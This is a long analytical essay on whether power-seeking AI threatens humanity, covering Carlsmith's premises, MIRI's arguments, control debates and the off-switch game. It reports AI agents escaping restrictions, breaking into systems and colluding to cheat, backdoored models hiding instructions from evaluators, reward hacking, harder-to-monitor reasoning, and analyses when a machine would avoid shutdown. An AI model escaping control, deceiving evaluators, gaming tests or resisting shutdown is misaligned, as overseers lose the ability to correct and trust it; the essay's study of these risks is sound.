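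Several researchers have tried to prove the general claim mathematically. Suppose a machine chooses between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of nine, and its favourite among the ten outcomes is random. The favourite is behind the second door nine times out of ten, so the machine usually takes the door that keeps more options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in 2021. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems. Even the two-door example has a difficulty, because the result depends on how one counts outcomes. Being switched off is a single outcome for a machine that cares only about its own future, but a machine that cares about the rest of the world would count the countless ways the world could go on without it, some of which may be just what it wants.

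In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek the other things on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources, and concludes that the tendencies he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

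Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is somewhat more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which of two options gives a machine more power without knowing what it wants. A bank is worth more than a laboratory to someone who wants to buy land, but less to someone who wants to make a vaccine. This problem mostly disappears for the machines the power premise is about, which have a good chance of controlling nearly everything, including both the bank and the laboratory.

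Machines with random desires are also a poor model of the ones companies build. Companies want machines that can finish long, difficult jobs, such as running a shipping business. Money and continued operation help with those jobs. The objections therefore don't refute the narrower claim that a machine has a reason to gain power at people's expense if it has a lasting goal that more resources would keep advancing, a realistic chance of getting them, and no strong aversion to the methods it would have to use.

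Most people meet the first condition to some degree, yet they don't spend their lives seeking power. Carlsmith replies that for most people the effort isn't worth it. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, a machine that doesn't seek power while it is hard to get might start once it becomes easy. But people also hold back because they think some ways of getting power are wrong, and developers can try to train machines to hold back too. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. It has a bad goal, but it might never consider hacking extra computers to pursue that goal better. He suspects that this restraint would be hard to maintain in a machine that plans well and understands what power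 could do for it.

### How a machine could get the wrong goals

If developers could reliably give machines good goals, instrumental convergence would do little harm. A machine whose goal was human flourishing would seek resources for that purpose and would presumably stop when people objected. So the argument also needs a reason to expect that machines will have bad goals.

One reason is that developers have to train machines on something they can measure, and the measurement is never quite what they want. Carlsmith describes an AI system that earned points in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle forever, hitting the same blocks. Another system learned to position its robot hand so that it falsely appeared to the human judge to be grasping an object. Such mistakes are usually easy to fix in weak systems, but they get harder to spot as machines find solutions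 that people would never have thought of.

MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, puts more weight on another reason, which would apply even if the measurement were perfect. Developers adjust an enormous number of internal values in a modern AI system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. Instead of a wish to have as many descendants as possible, people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which worked well until they invented junk food.

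The comparison with evolution has limits, because evolution couldn't look ahead. Developers can notice an unwanted habit, change the training and try again, as dog breeders do. MIRI answers that developers can do this only while mistakes are survivable, and that they can't safely test what a machine would do with the power to take over. A safe test could give the machine only pretend power, and a machine that recognised the test might behave differently with real power.

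### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith turned these ideas into an argument with six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
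| People have strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that looks attractive enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

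Carlsmith took the first figure mostly from forecasts of AI progress. His main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised tools might do the work that seems to need a planning agent. Both premises look nearly settled in late 2026, when companies sell AI agents that plan their own work and AI systems out-argue champion debaters. If both are true, his other four figures give a risk of about 10 per cent.

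The third premise compares the difficulty of building safe machines with that of building dangerous ones that seem safe enough to sell. Obviously dangerous machines are less of a concern because companies have good reasons not to use them, even if safe ones are difficult to build. Carlsmith thought that training machines out of seeking power whenever developers caught them at it might work quite well. He also thought that pretending to be harmless was a fairly specific behaviour, which would make sense only for machines that cared about the future and stood to gain a lot from being in use.

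The fourth premise describes a disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and make people more careful, though perhaps not the least responsible developers. Even a trillion-dollar disaster would fall far short of ending human power. Governments might respond with recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban, which is why he gave the fifth premise only 40 per cent.

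The product was about 5 per cent. It ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high figures for the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. Multiplying six probabilities makes it hard to reach a high result. Someone who gave every premise 80 per cent would get 26 per cent, and 90 per cent for each would give only 53 per cent.

### Why critics dispute the multiplication

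Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but critics doubt that people can make that assumption properly. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which implied a less than 2 per cent chance of winning it. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance, while betting markets gave him about 75 per cent. A candidate who has passed four difficult tests is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances at the remaining two should go up.

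Carlsmith's premises could be linked in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, his third, fourth and fifth premises are each 90 per cent likely, and if it is easy, each is 10 per cent likely. Someone who considers each premise separately will give each one 50 per cent and multiply them to get 12.5 per cent. The correct probability that all three are true is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as high.

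Carlsmith warned readers about this problem. He restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that the total is a minimum, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that figure much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference article, explains that disaster in Carlsmith's model requires six things to all go wrong, while in a later essay by Soares any one of several is enough.

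Soares's approach can make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it, slightly overestimate the probability of each and add them up. Ten routes with a 10 per cent chance each then seem to make disaster certain. If the routes are independent, the true figure is 65 per cent, and if they all depend on the same underlying failure, it could be as low as 10 per cent. Both calculations therefore depend on how closely the steps or routes are linked, which nobody has measured.

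### From 1 per cent to over 90

MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people as builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site, or to remove them because they might build a rival superintelligence. It doesn't expect the machine to hate them. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

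MIRI's argument relies on the claim that most goals a superintelligence could have would be fatal to people. MIRI compares humanity to someone holding lottery tickets, nearly all of which will lose. But as with Gallow's random desires, the risk depends on which goals training tends to produce. If training usually produces goals close to the intended ones, the far greater number of fatal goals matters little. *iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, says Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to reason from an older picture, in which AI takes off suddenly and pursues a precise mathematical goal.

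*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) looks for gaps in the argument. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, takes the risk seriously. One gap concerns what it means for a machine to have a goal. A machine that always did whatever best served one goal might well try to control everything. But a machine can help bring something about without looking for every possible way to do it. Grace imagines an AI system that works to make Walmart profitable. It makes sensible plans and business forecasts, but it never considers manipulating everyone's brains, because that isn't how such a worker behaves. Companies might prefer this kind of machine, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

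This describes many of the AI agents of 2026 quite well. Grace also imagined a future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. That part has held up less well, because demand for agents has grown enormously. Her argument about rule-following also depends on who suffers the damage. As with the companies Hendrycks describes, an owner may be happy with an agent that breaks rules if doing so harms only other people.

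Grace's second gap is about how close a machine's values have to be to ours. People disagree with each other about what matters, and most of us don't think it would be a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the future. So a machine with slightly different values might be no worse than a human stranger. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, and that leaving out only the value people place on variety might lead to a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace answers that leaving something out entirely is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing a list of values from memory. AI systems that learn to draw human faces from examples rarely leave out the nose. If they learn values equally well, small errors may not matter much.

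This reply would fail for a machine that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the right values, a danger she names herself. Its real values could be almost anything, and more examples of good behaviour might just make it better at pretending. Her case for optimism therefore depends on such machines being rare, much as Carlsmith's third premise does.

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose were more confident. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, quotes their description of it as "a tail risk worth considering" in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. They argued that developers can control an AI system far more directly than anyone can control a person. A parent or a government can only reward and punish what it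 sees, but a developer can read and change every number in the system and run the same experiment on it thousands of times. They also thought training would tend to remove a secret plot, because the parts of the network it occupied would be reused for something that improved performance.

*quick takes on ai is easy to control* replies that there is a huge gap between having all the numbers and understanding what they do. Researchers may eventually close that gap, but perhaps only after the machines have become dangerous. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* adds that methods for shaping systems less intelligent than people may not work once systems are more intelligent than people. Pope says in *The conscience of AI*, an Oregon State University profile of him, that many arguments made before there was any real AI "turned out to be totally wrong". He is partly right, since today's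 systems have learned a great deal about what people want from human writing. But as Carlsmith points out, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too.

Other estimates fall in between, though they are often about different events. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI disrupts ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20 per cent, whether by killing or enslaving people or by causing a disaster such as a major war. Humanity would survive most of the disasters his estimate covers.

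### What AI systems have done since

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the first year after the book came out. The most serious event it describes took place at OpenAI, where AI agents began to escape their restrictions in May 2026 and reached the internet. In July, some of them broke into other companies' systems. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and get resources. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged this only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements suggested.

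The incident weakens the claim that AI is easy to control, though it doesn't refute a 1 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction. It is also the kind of warning Carlsmith expected. The slow disclosure matters for his fifth premise, because people can't correct a failure they don't know about. Someone who had been unimpressed by MIRI's view and found the book underwhelming wrote a forum post in September titled *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. If many people reacted the same way, the incident may have made a strong response to the next one more likely.

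Models can also hide information from the people who test them. MIRI describes a January 2024 Anthropic paper, *Sleeper Agents*, about a model that was given secret instructions in training. The model hid them during evaluations and tried, not very competently, to work out when lying would make its release more likely. Anthropic had planted the instructions on purpose, so the test doesn't show how often such plans arise by accident. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview. MIRI warns that observers may dismiss this kind of deception because the first models to try it are bad at it.

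Capable models don't necessarily misbehave, since one of the six that Vaid tested never cheated. Developers also correct much bad behaviour through repeated training and feedback. MIRI accepts this, but argues that the correction changes a model's surface behaviour without giving it the goals its developers intended.

MIRI compares training an AI system to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which actions get it whipped, but it doesn't come to care whether you live, and it may still eat you if you forget to feed it. Pope and Belrose's main point, that training directly changes the network that produces an AI system's behaviour, counts against the comparison, because a tiger's trainer can't directly change its brain.

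### Is bad conduct a sign of a wish for power?

Most AI agents that cheat on tests probably want to pass them, like most people who cheat on exams, and have no wider aim of gaining power. A machine with a settled aim of that kind would show it across unrelated tasks, and would sometimes give up an easy reward for more control later. In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating mostly faded when a fresh agent took over. That looks much more like a reaction to a faulty test and a bad example than a lasting ambition.

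The agents at OpenAI are a harder case because they gathered resources, and Yudkowsky and colleagues report that they also investigated their own mortality. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But some of the agents sacrificed themselves, which a machine that valued its own survival above everything else wouldn't do. The simplest explanation is that they wanted resources to do well at their tasks. Their behavior is better evidence that AI systems will seek power as a means to other goals than that any of them wants it for its own sake.

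The motive premise requires only that a machine seek power as a means to some other goal. A machine that always tried to finish its task, and always took whatever helped, could push people aside without caring about power for its own sake. The evidence doesn't yet show that machines have goals that last from one task to the next and that they would defend against correction over months or years. Without such goals, agents can still do serious damage, as they did in the summer, but they are unlikely to carry out a long campaign to disempower humanity.

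Pessimists answer that a machine with such a goal would hide it until it could win. Good behaviour in tests therefore can't rule out such a goal, but it isn't evidence for one either, since a harmless machine would behave just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to learn a machine's goals without relying on how it behaves when watched. Pope and Belrose were right that developers can look inside a machine, but developers still can't reliably read its goals there.

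## Can people control something more intelligent than themselves?

The premise that intelligence is power seems to undermine the conclusion that people should lock in control of AI. If a large advantage in intelligence brings a large advantage in power, then machines far more intelligent than people will also be far more powerful, and the weaker side doesn't usually control the stronger one. If AI would put people in the position gorillas are in now, it makes little sense to recommend that people control AI.

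The strongest version of the power premise, that the more intelligent side always wins, does contradict the case for locking in human control. Someone who accepts that version should try to stop people from building superhuman AI. On a weaker version, intelligence helps but resources matter too. That leaves room for control, because people start out owning the money, the land, the power stations and the weapons. But it also makes the danger smaller, since a machine is less likely to overthrow people if their resources can make up for its greater intelligence. A defender of the argument can't use the strong version to prove the danger and then switch to the weak one to show that control will work.

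People could control a more intelligent AI system if they didn't have to overpower it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes controlling a system's options, meaning what it could successfully do, from controlling its motives. Limits on options get harder to maintain as the system gets more capable, but a system motivated to accept correction won't use its abilities against the people correcting it. People would also shape its motives early, while they still had most of the power. So the power premise and the control conclusion can both be true, but only if developers can give a system the right motives before they need to rely on them.

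### Why pessimists expect control to fail

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that December that he knew of very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and could name only a baby controlling its mother. Hinton doesn't treat this as proof that control will fail. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that people still had "a good chance of managing the risks", according to Henry (2026) in *Whatever the Odds*.

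Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is much less hopeful. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he points out that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence, and argues that they could never control it fully. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them.

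*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the dilemma Yampolskiy draws from this. A machine that takes orders literally is unsafe, and a machine that makes all the decisions is no longer under anyone's control. But this leaves out the two kinds of control between these extremes, which people use with taxi drivers. Yampolskiy also argues that a machine can't comply with an order to disobey, because obeying the order would violate it. A new recruit couldn't comply with that order either, but armies still function.

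Yampolskiy's arguments show that control can't be both complete and safe. This is a weaker conclusion than it sounds, because control is rarely complete. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a schoolteacher, who can be in control of a class without the physical control that engineers have over a nuclear power plant. A teacher can recover from a bad lesson, but Yampolskiy's focus on the worst case is more reasonable for machines that could do irreversible harm, since control that works 99 per cent of the time might not be enough.

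The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, makes a more detailed case in *Control Inversion*. He thinks meaningful control requires that people can understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they would have almost none of these abilities with a superintelligence. He allows that developers might achieve control by building systems whose safety they could formally prove and increasing the systems' abilities gradually, but only if they reversed nearly all their present priorities.

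His main illustration is a chief executive whose company runs at 50 times her speed. While she spends ten minutes on a memo, her staff put in more than a full working day. While she sleeps for eight hours, they have 400 hours, or ten working weeks. As Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells it in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well but can't wait weeks for every answer, so they find ways to route decisions around her until the company runs itself. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive".

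### Speed, understanding and conflicting goals

The chief executive has several problems at once, and they need different solutions.

Her first problem is that her staff work too fast for her to supervise. Even if they were completely loyal and no cleverer than she is, she couldn't review most of their decisions, and her orders to stop would often arrive too late. Instead of trying to review each decision, she could set the rules her staff follow when making them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar change for AI, in which people keep authority over a system's objectives, the limits it works within and the procedures for stepping in.

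She could also make the company wait. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to argue that compulsory approvals slow down a superintelligent agent more than a human one. Suppose an approval takes 10 days and work can continue in the meantime. A human team that needs 100 days to solve a problem loses no time. An AI system that needs one day must wait all 10, so its speed advantage falls from a hundredfold to tenfold. This works only if the system can't get round the approval or talk an official into granting it. The wait also takes away most of what the company gained by using AI, so rivals who skip it will get ahead unless the law makes everyone wait.

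Her second problem is understanding the company's memos. If she couldn't follow them, her approval would be guesswork even if the company slowed down to her pace. Understanding matters less when a system can do only a narrow range of things. In an earlier essay, Keep the Future Human, Aguirre points out that nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. But everyone knows that it will only play chess, and its owner can close the laptop. With a general system, people can't predict even what kind of thing it will do. Understanding also matters less when a result is easy to check. A computer can verify a proof that no person could have found, but nobody can verify a thirty-year plan for an economy until much of the thirty years has passed.

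The third problem is that the staff may have different goals from hers, in which case they could exploit the other two problems against her. Well-meaning staff who work while she sleeps might accidentally exceed their instructions, but hostile staff could use the time to take her company. Here Aguirre's argument is close to the power premise. If control is a contest with something faster and better at strategy, people should expect to lose it.

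Aguirre also argues that people would lose control to a superintelligence even if it were perfectly aligned with them, because it would think so much faster and more deeply that their control would be impossible or meaningless. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason why good intentions might make this worse. An AI system with exactly the right idea of human welfare would still sometimes expect people to veto something that would benefit them. It would judge each such veto harmful, so it would have a reason to make people's authority matter less while leaving it formally in place. The paper compares the result to a government Alexis de Tocqueville feared, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", which would keep its citizens in permanent childhood.

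This is a strong argument that people could lose control of an AI even if it is aligned. People who lost control in this way would lose their authority and perhaps their independence, but probably not their lives. The argument therefore can't support the step from "people will lose control" to "people will die", which also requires the AI's goals to conflict with people's goals.

### Babies, shareholders and voters

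People often control others who are more expert than they are. Hinton's exception, a baby and its mother, is the least encouraging example. A baby gets what it needs by crying because evolution made parents care intensely about their children, but it has no authority to choose its bedtime or dismiss its mother. In 2025 Hinton suggested trying to give AI something like a mother's instincts. If developers succeeded, people might be cared for very well, much as Butler's horses and dogs would be, but they wouldn't be in control.

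Shareholders have real authority over managers who know far more about the business, partly because managers often own shares and so gain when the owners do. The law also punishes theft and false accounts. Other people want the manager's job, and the board can dismiss a manager who performs badly. Owners who can't read a balance sheet can hire an auditor to check it.

The right to dismiss someone isn't much use to an owner who can't tell when to use it. In Ajeya Cotra's analogy, which *High level hopes for AI alignment* describes, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no auditor or trusted adult to ask for advice. The child must hire an adult to run the company and look after the child's life. The child has all of a shareholder's legal powers, but a dishonest candidate can easily sound as good as an honest one, and may sound better, because an honest candidate might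 bring up rules the child dislikes, such as a bedtime.

Voters control officials who know much more than they do about interest rates or sewage. They don't need to understand the policies in detail, because opposition parties, journalists and courts employ people who do, and voters can see for themselves whether prices have doubled. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that this kind of control has limits. People can contest a use of power only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and that takes abilities close to those of the people they are challenging. Elections also depend on people carrying out the result. A president who refuses to leave office needs soldiers and officials to keep obeying, and they may decide not to.

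Some of these supports would carry over to AI better than others:

- **Shared interests** would have to come from training. A manager can want shares because people already want money, but developers have to create whatever an AI system wants.
- **Law** can't frighten a machine with prison. It can make the owner pay for what the machine does, which works as long as the owner is really in charge of it.
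- **Dismissal** is easier with AI in some ways, since a system needs no notice and has no union. But a company can depend so heavily on a system that switching it off would ruin the company, and if AI staffed the police and the army, nobody else would be there to enforce a dismissal.
- **Competition among agents** may carry over best. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, hopes that aligned AI systems can keep misaligned ones in check.

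Barak's idea would let people rely on AI systems' judgement, as shareholders rely on an auditor's. It depends on the systems being independent of each other. Two copies of the same model will probably have the same faults. Most of Vaid's agents behaved honestly alone, but the agents copied each other's cheating when they worked together.

These precedents show that people can control someone who knows more than they do, but none involves a person more intelligent than all of their controllers combined. A manager, for example, is one person among millions of similar ability, and much of what restrains her is other people's intelligence. The forum post *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues from history that when one side is much smarter and better organised, it tends to rebuild its surroundings to suit itself, and formal checks stop mattering. Human precedents are therefore most useful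 for AI systems somewhat better than people, and become less informative as the gap grows.

### The off-switch game

If outside restraints weaken as machines improve, it becomes more important that machines are corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* compares corrigibility to a constitution, under which officials accept that others can narrow or revoke their mandate.

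But a machine with a job to finish has a reason to resist being switched off. As Russell likes to say, a robot can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. In a 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the robot's goals. At best, the robot became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, so it would not be much use for fetching coffee.

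*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. If she switches it off, the robot gains information about her preferences that an accidental shutdown would not provide.

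Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first asks a human who judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking is better by 4, and the robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because she will use it only when the action is bad.

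Real people make mistakes. If the human blocks a good action with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability, asking is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, or 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 0.4, this equals the 2 that the robot expects from acting alone, so it no longer has an incentive to ask.

That figure matches the robot's own chance of being wrong, 0.4, because when gains and losses are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident.

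| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Human error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 2 | 6 | 40 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8 | 9 | 10 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1 per cent |

At 99 per cent confidence, even a perfect judge adds only 0.1, so asking isn't worthwhile if the delay loses more than 1 per cent of a good action's value. The slow chief executive's staff were in this position. They had nothing against her, but her answers took too long to be worth waiting for.

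Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula. They assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Let π be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ the rate at which π rises as the action's true value to her rises. Let *C* be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from deferring is then:

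Δ = *σ*² E[π′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

The first part is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's doubt and how closely her choices follow her real interests. The second part is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random. In this version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring to her more attractive than in the worked example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

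The model also shows when a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They are obviously right, but the example is rather worrying, because adults might be as unfit to decide when to switch off a machine far more intelligent than people as the toddler is to decide when to switch off the car.

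### Deference as a commitment

Designers could respond by keeping the robot uncertain about what the human wants, but a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants keeps asking about things it could have worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less valuable to its owner, more sharply so when it has many actions to choose from. Companies would therefore have to accept worse performance in exchange for deference. The uncertainty would also tend to disappear by itself. In the model, the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision about the switch, but a real AI system could read what people have written and watch what they do, moving down the table as it learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that such a robot might disable its switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to act.

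A perfectly rational human doesn't solve the problem either if the machine has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system whose only goal is to help such a person will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose that four out of ten proposals are worth +10 and the rest −10, and that only the machine can tell them apart. If it submits them all, the human rejects every one, because they lose 2 on average. If the machine quietly carries out the good ones, she gains 4 per proposal on average. She would gain as much if the machine submitted only the good proposals and she approved them all, but then her approval wouldn't protect her from a machine that was wrong or dishonest.

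A machine that defers to people only because they might know better will defer less as it improves. If people want it to keep deferring, they probably have to build in a commitment to defer even when it is sure that they are wrong. People often keep such commitments themselves. A footballer leaves the pitch after a mistaken red card, and a minister who thinks the voters have been foolish still hands over the office.

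Committing a machine to defer to people blocks some good actions, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, the machine is 99 per cent sure its action is good, and the human overseeing it errs one time in ten. By the machine's estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so deferring loses 0.9. But the machine's values may be wrong, so that actions it rates as good are worth −10. Acting is then worth −10 and deferring −1, because people stop nine bad actions in ten. On these figures, people should insist on deference if the chance of bad values is above about 9 per cent. If the bad actions were worth −100, a chance of 1 per cent would be enough. The machine and its overseers can agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about deferring, because the machine assumes its values are right and the overseers have reason to doubt them.

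These figures assume that people still recognise nine out of ten bad actions. A commitment to obey people protects them much less if they can't tell good plans from bad ones. If their judgement were no better than a coin toss, the chance of bad values would have to be about 49 per cent before deference was worthwhile at the original stakes.

Nobody yet knows how to make such a commitment reliable in a very capable machine. Carlsmith proposes starting with situations where an AI system couldn't get away with misbehaving. Developers would train it to follow instructions there, make sure it wasn't just pretending, which is the hard part, and study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could trust it where it could get away with misbehaving. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty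 well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Can people see and judge well enough?

People could trust a commitment more if they could find it inside the machine. Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI system is computing from the numbers inside it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how its models work, because this had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision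 for Interpretability*.

The change came partly because an easier method, reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models do more of their thinking internally, people need tools for looking inside them just to see as much as they did before.

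Interpretability tools are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Henry quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Similarly, a blurry medical scan can reveal a tumour but can also miss one. The tools could therefore justify switching a system off sooner than they could justify trusting it with power.

People could also ask AI to help them judge, as shareholders ask auditors. This already works where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from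 didn't improve the results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts when choosing experiments with measurable results.

AI does much worse where the only standard is good judgement. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences, and asked models to pick the better of each pair. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

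The test has only 92 pairs, so random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times out of 20. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below chance needn't mean that a model's judgement is systematically wrong. But the newer models show no sign of catching up with people at this task, although they are far better than the older ones at many others.

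Baig and colleagues had to use human preferences as the right answers because nobody knows which proposals are really better. This will become a bigger problem if models improve, because a model with much better judgement than the researchers would disagree with them quite often and lose marks each time. People would then have to decide whether they or the model was wrong, like the eight-year-old choosing between adults.

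## What would locking in human control consist of?

Even if people can control machines more intelligent than themselves, someone has to exercise that control and enforce the rules on the companies and governments that would gain by ignoring them. The last step of the argument is that the danger of AI justifies lasting human authority over it, and this step therefore depends on what kind of authority the danger requires.

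### From competition to a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could destroy most of what people value even if nobody attacked anyone. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that spend time on friendship, jokes or art have less time to work, so minds that only work can afford more copies. Businesses might then replace whole minds with modules that each do one mental task, until the economy was hugely productive but nobody in it was conscious.

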